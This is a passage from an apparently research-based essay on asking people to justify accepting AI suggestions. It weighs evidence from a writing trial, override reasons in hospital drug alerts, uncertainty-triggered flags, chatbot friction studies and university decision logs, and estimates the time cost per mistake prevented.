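Two earlier results fit parts of this account. Koriat and colleagues' participants gained nothing from writing a supporting reason after they had chosen an answer, and Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made. Both results suggest that people can give reasons without reconsidering, but neither shows that writing a reason about AI output makes people hold more firmly to a bad decision.

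The writing trial is evidence that giving reasons doesn't usually harden first impressions. Students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than those who didn't. If they had mostly been defending their first impressions, the two groups should have accepted about the same number. Unlike Koriat and colleagues' participants, the students who gave reasons could look for one before they chose.

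Researchers also disagree about how much motivated reasoning matters elsewhere. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, Not Biased*, concluded that a lack of reasoning better explains why people fall for partisan fake news than motivated reasoning does. If the same is true of AI suggestions, getting people to think should usually help. Committing to an answer also did not make Nguyen and Do's students stubborn. Among the 42 who answered first without guidance, the number choosing the AI's wrong option rose from 17 to 27 after they saw its response. But they had only picked an option, and might have held to it more firmly if they had also written down why.

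A prompt could prevent some mistaken acceptances and make the remaining ones harder to undo. The trial could not detect this because it ended once students had decided whether to accept the theory. A follow-up could take all the students who accepted the invented theory, show them that its references don't exist, and count how many in each group change their minds. If those who had written reasons changed their minds less often, a justification prompt would be risky for work that goes through many drafts, where an early mistake could otherwise be corrected.

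### When the prompt becomes routine

In the writing trial, some students reused the same phrase within eight decisions. Hospital records show what the reasons people give can look like after millions of decisions.

At the Saudi hospitals, the most common reason for overriding an alert was "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode it. That reason and the option for selecting no reason accounted for 81% of overrides. Doctors typed their own text in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh". A few were informative. In one, the doctor explained that a patient was struggling with refills due on different dates and was getting all the prescriptions at once.

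American primary care providers gave tidier reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts, but not necessarily better ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides and judged 158 of them inappropriate because the combination put the patient at risk or made a drug less effective. The most common reason, chosen 44% of the time, was "will monitor as recommended". Providers can choose it as quickly as they can dismiss the alert, and it looks good in the record whether or not anyone does the monitoring. Providers chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation only 18 times.

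*High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* cites studies in which doctors overrode about 50% of drug-allergy alerts in 1995, 80% in 2002 and 90% in 2013. One explanation for the rise is alert fatigue, in which people learn to ignore constant interruptions. But the figures come from separate studies, and the alerts may also have become less useful. Only about 40% of the opioid reactions behind the alerts in the 2013 data were likely to be true allergies, so doctors had good grounds to override many of them.

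Fatigue doesn't easily explain the results from the Japanese hospital. Its roughly 550 doctors received only 1,449 of these alerts in a year, fewer than three each on average, even counting repeated attempts at the same prescription. Hardly anyone could have grown tired of the prompt, yet nearly all the recorded reasons were "others". Nasuhara and colleagues suspect negligence. Another possibility is that doctors had just discussed the case with a pharmacist and saw no point in entering the explanation again.

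Doctors do seem to write useful explanations in some systems. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times and left 98 comments, or about one for every eight overrides. In the comments, they mentioned patients who couldn't tolerate the drug, disagreed with the recommendation or complained about the interruption.

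None of these records shows whether people think less carefully about their twentieth justification than their first. Research on computer security warnings comes closer to answering this, because it follows the same people over time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), who found that people pay less attention to a warning as it recurs, and that changing its appearance slows the decline. A warning is easier to ignore than a box that requires text, but the single letters that the Saudi doctors entered suggest that this difference may not last.

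The same problem could arise with AI agents that ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. If nearly every request is harmless, the user learns that "yes" is nearly always right. Requiring a typed reason would slow each approval, but after a few hundred harmless requests the user might just type "ok" as the reason.

### When an AI writes the reason

A user can avoid the effort of a justification prompt by asking a chatbot to write the justification. Tao and colleagues had no obvious way to prevent this. Their students worked online, and nearly half said they had used AI on the draft itself. The researchers do not report checking whether any of the reasons came from AI.

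Participants in the trial probably didn't often use a chatbot to write their justifications. A chatbot would be unlikely to justify a decision with "I don't need it", and pasting in its suggestion takes longer than typing a few words. With no grade at stake, a short answer was also the easiest option.

Longer, graded justifications would give students more reason to write them with AI. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require students to keep a "decision log" explaining in 50 to 75 words why they adopted or rejected each AI output. A log for eight suggestions would be 400 to 600 words, longer than the average proposal in the trial. A student who used AI to save time on the proposal would have the same reason to use it for the log.

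If a student asks a chatbot to write a reason for accepting a suggestion, it will produce a fluent one whether the suggestion is good or bad, and the student may not read the suggestion or the reason closely. A student who asks whether a theory is real is trying to check it, and an AI tool that can search the web might find that the cited journal doesn't exist. But the student is then relying on a second AI output and can mistakenly accept that too.

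An instructor who reads the log may be unable to tell which of these happened, or whether the student did the thinking alone. An AI-written answer hides what a vague one would reveal, that the student may not have thought much, and it could also get past an automated judge like the one in the programming experiment. Students would find it harder to fake an in-person discussion of one or two of their logged decisions, but this would take up both their time and the instructor's.

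## What does a prompt cost for each mistake it prevents?

A justification prompt takes time on every suggestion but can prevent a mistaken acceptance only when the suggestion is flawed. The time spent per mistake prevented therefore depends heavily on how common flawed suggestions are. Tao and colleagues did not calculate this, but they recorded how long students took, so this section uses those times to make its own rough estimate.

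### From three minutes to over an hour

Among students who did not accept everything, writing reasons added about 176 seconds to the median time for eight suggestions, or 22 seconds each. Acceptance of flawed suggestions was 24 percentage points lower when students wrote reasons.

If a share *f* of all suggestions is flawed, each reason prevents 0.24 × *f* mistaken acceptances on average. The extra time per mistake prevented is then

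22 / (0.24 × *f*) ≈ 92 / *f* seconds.

In the trial *f* was 0.5, which gives about three minutes. The table also shows what happens when flaws are rarer.

| Suggestions that are flawed | Reasons per mistake prevented | Extra time per mistake prevented | Flawed share of accepted suggestions, without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 3 minutes | 45% | 32% |
| 10% | 42 | 15 minutes | 8% | 5% |
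| 2% | 208 | 76 minutes | 1.6% | 1.0% |

An example of 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them flawed, shows where the last two columns come from. At the trial's acceptance rates, people who give no reasons accept 65 flawed suggestions and 729 sound ones, so 8% of what they accept is flawed. People who give reasons accept 41 flawed suggestions and 774 sound ones, which lowers the share to 5%. Writing those reasons takes them about six hours.

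### What could make the estimate wrong

The biggest assumption is that the prompt still lowers acceptance of flawed output by 24 points when flaws are rare. Nobody has tested this. Someone who has just justified 40 good suggestions may not look hard at the next one, because people pay less attention to repeated warnings. If the effect were half as large at a flaw rate of 10%, preventing one mistake would take about half an hour instead of 15 minutes. The effect could also be larger than assumed, as Tao and colleagues think it might be in graded work.

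The figure of 22 extra seconds per suggestion leaves out students who accepted everything, whereas the 24 points covers all students. Including them changes little: weighting the medians by the size of each subgroup gives about 21 seconds overall. Students who accepted everything took only about 9 seconds longer per suggestion when they had to give reasons, but there were few of them in the justification group. A more serious problem is that the comparison group already had to click "accept" or "reject" eight times. The extra time would be longer compared with a tool that applies every suggestion at one click.

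The prompt's effect on sound suggestions could change the calculation more. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose by 5 points in the trial, but the confidence interval includes a fall of about 3.8 points for a typical student. Such a fall would hardly matter if half of the suggestions were flawed. But if 10% were flawed, the prompt would prevent 2.4 mistaken acceptances per 100 suggestions and cause 3.4 mistaken rejections. At 2%, it would cause nearly eight mistaken rejections for each mistaken acceptance it prevented. The trial gives little reason to worry about sound suggestions in a similar setting, but it was too small to rule out this problem for a tool that is nearly always right.

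### When is a reason worth writing?

Considering only time, a prompt is worthwhile when a mistake takes the user more than 92 / *f* seconds to fix. If removing an invented theory from a finished proposal takes an hour, asking for reasons is worthwhile when more than about 2.5% of suggestions contain something that bad. If the typical mistake takes ten minutes to fix, the threshold is about 15%. The prompt would not be worthwhile for clumsy phrases that take a minute to fix, even if every suggestion had one.

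Some mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose or a deleted database, matter much more than an hour of work. For these, writing a reason can be worthwhile even when flaws are very rare, provided that the person writing it can recognize the flaw. It makes sense to ask for reasons only where flaws are frequent or serious. For example, a writing tool might require a reason for accepting new evidence but not for accepting a comma change.

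### Asking only when the AI is unsure

An obvious way to find the likely flaws is to use the AI's own uncertainty. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of this called selective friction. The user always sees the AI's prediction, and a yellow flag appears when the AI is too uncertain. The flag doesn't require a written reason, but a tool could use the same trigger to ask for one.

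For a yes-or-no prediction, they measure uncertainty by entropy. If the AI gives a probability *p* to "yes", the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The entropy of the AI's prediction is 0 when the AI is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when its probability is 50%. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a flag appears. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the flag would appear whenever the AI's probability was between about 11% and 89%. A suggestion to restructure an essay has no such single probability, so a writing tool would need another way to estimate how likely the suggestion was to be wrong.

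The method depends on calibration, meaning that answers the AI gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Sargeant and colleagues note that models can be accurate and still badly calibrated. Wrong answers given with high confidence trigger no flag, and users may be least likely to notice these errors on their own.

Even perfect calibration leaves a gap. Imagine an AI that makes 900 predictions at 97% confidence and 100 at 70%. It gets 27 of the confident ones wrong and 30 of the unsure ones. If prompts work as well as they did in the writing trial, the two policies compare like this:

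| Ask for a reason on | Mistakes prevented | Reasons per mistake prevented | Extra time per mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 unsure predictions | 7.2 | 14 | 5 minutes |
| The 900 confident predictions | 6.5 | 139 | 51 minutes |

Prompting users only on low-confidence predictions takes a tenth as many prompts for each mistake prevented, but nearly half of the errors get no prompt. Users might also start to treat the lack of a prompt as a sign that the output is fine. If that raised acceptance of the 27 high-confidence errors from 65% to 90%, it would add almost seven mistaken acceptances and cancel nearly all of the benefit.

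Predictions can also be less certain for some groups of people than for others. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of loan applications, where past discrimination can leave some groups with little credit history. Because predictions about those applicants are less certain, a threshold that looks neutral would flag them more often and could expose them to slower, more burdensome reviews. They think flagging a prediction is less risky under UK law than withholding it, though either could amount to unlawful discrimination. Their legal analysis considers hypothetical systems, and they say it is uncertain whether such flags improve decisions in practice.

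### Other ways to choose

A tool could instead prompt users based on how much they know. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 100 people to answer 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, with the option to click to see a language model's answer. In one group, participants who had outscored the model on a topic in a warm-up quiz saw a message comparing their score with the model's and had to click again to see its answer.

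People in that group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. But they also looked at them less often in biology, where nobody had done well enough on the quiz to get the extra step. Collins and colleagues suggest that the messages about other topics may have lowered people's opinion of the model in general, or raised their confidence in themselves.

People became warier where there was no prompt, which is the opposite of the spillover imagined above. The effect probably depends on the prompt's wording. Telling people that the model scores worse than they do gives them grounds to distrust it everywhere, while only asking them for a reason gives them less information. The experiment also measured how often people consulted the AI, not whether they accepted its wrong answers, and five quiz questions per topic are a crude test of expertise.

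A third approach is to stop asking once the user has done some thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested this with 398 people who wrote a short essay about the four-day workweek. In one group, the AI only coached people until their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. After that, it would write text for them. In a comparison group, the AI became available to write text after the same delays, regardless of what people had written. Others had an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

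People who had to engage first spent longer on the essay than those who used the ordinary chatbot, but less time on a second task, in which everyone judged eight AI-written passages without help. Total time did not differ significantly, so the requirement shifted time between the tasks without clearly adding to the total. It also didn't make people noticeably better at spotting flawed passages. Across all groups, participants correctly identified only 779 of 1,592, or 49%.

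The comparison with a plain delay is weak because Su and colleagues recruited the delay group later instead of randomizing everyone together, and 34 of its 94 members submitted without getting the feature, 14 of them due to a software fault. Still, the results show that a timer is a poor substitute for tracking what people do. When the feature unlocked for the other 60, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing.

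Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent for a justification prompt, which would be to skip it for someone who has already opened the cited source or edited the suggestion, and show it to someone who is accepting everything within seconds. In the writing trial, students who accepted all eight suggestions without giving reasons typically took under a minute. Software could easily detect them, and a prompt shown only to them would take up none of careful users' time.

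### How much will users put up with?

Prompts take time, and people who find them annoying may also evade them or switch to another tool. Tao and colleagues do not report how students felt about writing reasons. Buçinca and colleagues found that people somewhat disliked the stricter designs in the meal experiment, though the differences in ratings were small.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with six deliberately awkward chatbots, with an ordinary one, and without AI. The table shows how many points workload and frustration rose on a standard questionnaire, compared with the ordinary chatbot.

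| What the user had to do | Extra workload | Extra frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Slide a control to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Work from the chatbot's questions, since it gave no answers | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Make do with one sentence per reply | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Hold down four keys to read the reply | 4.6 | 5.7 |
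| Draft an answer before seeing the reply | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Write without AI | 3.4 | 1.7 |

All six designs slowed people down. With an ordinary chatbot, people finished in about three minutes, which was faster than working without AI. With each of the six designs, they took longer on average than without AI, and the slowest design more than doubled the ordinary chatbot's time.

None of these designs was a justification prompt, but drafting an answer first was probably the closest, since it also made people put their own thoughts into words. It was by far the least irritating design. People seemed to mind effort less when it went into the writing itself. One participant described having to supply 100 words to get back 50 as "not a good trade-off", and another complained of writing "things for the sake of writing things". People could easily make the second complaint if they had to justify accepting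 a corrected comma.

Some people cheated to reach the minimum length. One added strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. This happened in a single session of about an hour, with a researcher running the study.

When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own tool, many wanted friction they could turn on and off. One liked being questioned while working out ideas but wanted direct answers on request. Others preferred to write alone and use the AI only for editing, when questions about their argument would have come too late. A switch would probably reduce resentment, but it would also let the people who most need the prompt, those who accept everything in under a minute, turn it off.

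The one clear benefit of the awkward designs was that people felt more ownership of what they had written. The study didn't count mistaken acceptances, so it can't show whether any of the designs was worth the irritation.

### Decision logs at university

Some instructors already require written reasons as coursework. At CQUniversity in Australia, Elkhodr and Gide developed the method behind the decision logs mentioned earlier. They describe it in a 2026 Times Higher Education article, *Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy*. Students can accept, modify or reject an AI output, and must give a reason of 50 to 75 words that cites a standard or professional reasoning. The documented process counts for 70% of the mark and the finished product for 30%. Students must also defend their work in a supervised session.

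At 40 words a minute, typing an entry of 50 to 75 words takes 75 to 113 seconds, whereas the prompt in the writing trial added 22 seconds in total. If longer reasons prevented no more mistakes than short ones, preventing one mistake when 10% of outputs are flawed would take between 50 and 80 minutes. Longer reasons may well work better, since a stock phrase like "worth adding" isn't enough to fill 50 words, but no experiment has compared the two lengths. Someone also has to read the logs, and for a class of 200 with ten entries each, reading alone would take around seven to ten hours.

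The logs are also meant to teach students and give instructors something to grade. The time students spend writing partly serves those purposes, so it would be unfair to judge the logs only by this measure.

The evidence that logs improve decisions is thin. *Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum* (Elkhodr and Gide, 2025) covers 18 groups of students designing a supermarket kiosk and reports that 84% of the groups moved beyond passive acceptance of AI output. But the instructions made passive acceptance almost impossible. In one exercise, each group had to log exactly ten AI suggestions and implement four, modify three and reject three. The study also had no comparison group without logs, and its analysis left out three groups that had not followed the required templates.

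Elkhodr and Gide recommend a compulsory rejection quota because it forces students to use their own judgment. That may be useful as a classroom exercise, but as a check on real work it guarantees mistakes whenever there are fewer flawed suggestions than required rejections. If one of ten suggestions is flawed, a student who must reject three will reject at least two sound ones.

Students also missed errors when they had to explain their corrections in writing. In another exercise, groups had to find at least eight errors in an AI's diagram of how data moved through the kiosk system and explain each correction in 30 to 50 words. More than half the groups had trouble noticing when the AI mixed up what was inside the system and what was outside it, and a similar share overlooked missing steps for handling problems such as a failed payment.

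For instructors who want to start small, the Times Higher Education article suggests logging only two or three key outputs. This is a form of selective prompting, and it would cut the typing time for a ten-entry log from 12–19 minutes to about four.

### Logs as part of a larger course

*From tool to scaffold* (Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole teaching program that included logs, with 53 undergraduates learning academic writing in English in Saudi Arabia. The students were in two existing classes that followed the same syllabus for 11 weeks. One class, with 31 students, also learned to plan prompts, compare outlines, revise drafts, check claims and citations, and use AI responsibly. For each major assignment, these students logged their prompts, the AI's output, what they accepted or rejected, and why.

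| | AI program: before | After | Ordinary teaching: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test (out of 20) | 11.2 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Digital critical thinking questionnaire (out of 100) | 57.0 | 89.8 | 56.1 | 56.2 |

We can't tell how much of this came from writing reasons, because the logs were one part of a program that also trained students to check sources. There were also only two classes, so any difference in teaching or class atmosphere would look like an effect of the program. Alshehri and colleagues call the size of the gains a preliminary upper bound. They note that the novelty of the tools may have raised scores and that the questionnaire asked about the behaviors the students had just practiced.

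In the ordinary class, the average questionnaire score changed by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For 22 students with whole-number scores, that means 21 got the same total 11 weeks later and the other gained one point. People rarely answer 20 questions so consistently, so the comparison on critical thinking deserves little weight until someone explains the result.

The Saudi students' accounts are more relevant to mistaken acceptance. All 31 described finding and fixing errors in AI output, and one removed a citation after discovering that the study didn't exist. In the writing trial, only 14 of the 64 students who gave reasons recorded any doubt about the invented theory. The Saudi students were describing their habits after a course that taught them to check citations, so their reports are less reliable than a count of decisions. But if the difference between the two groups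 is real, training in how to check may have contributed more than having to write down a reason.
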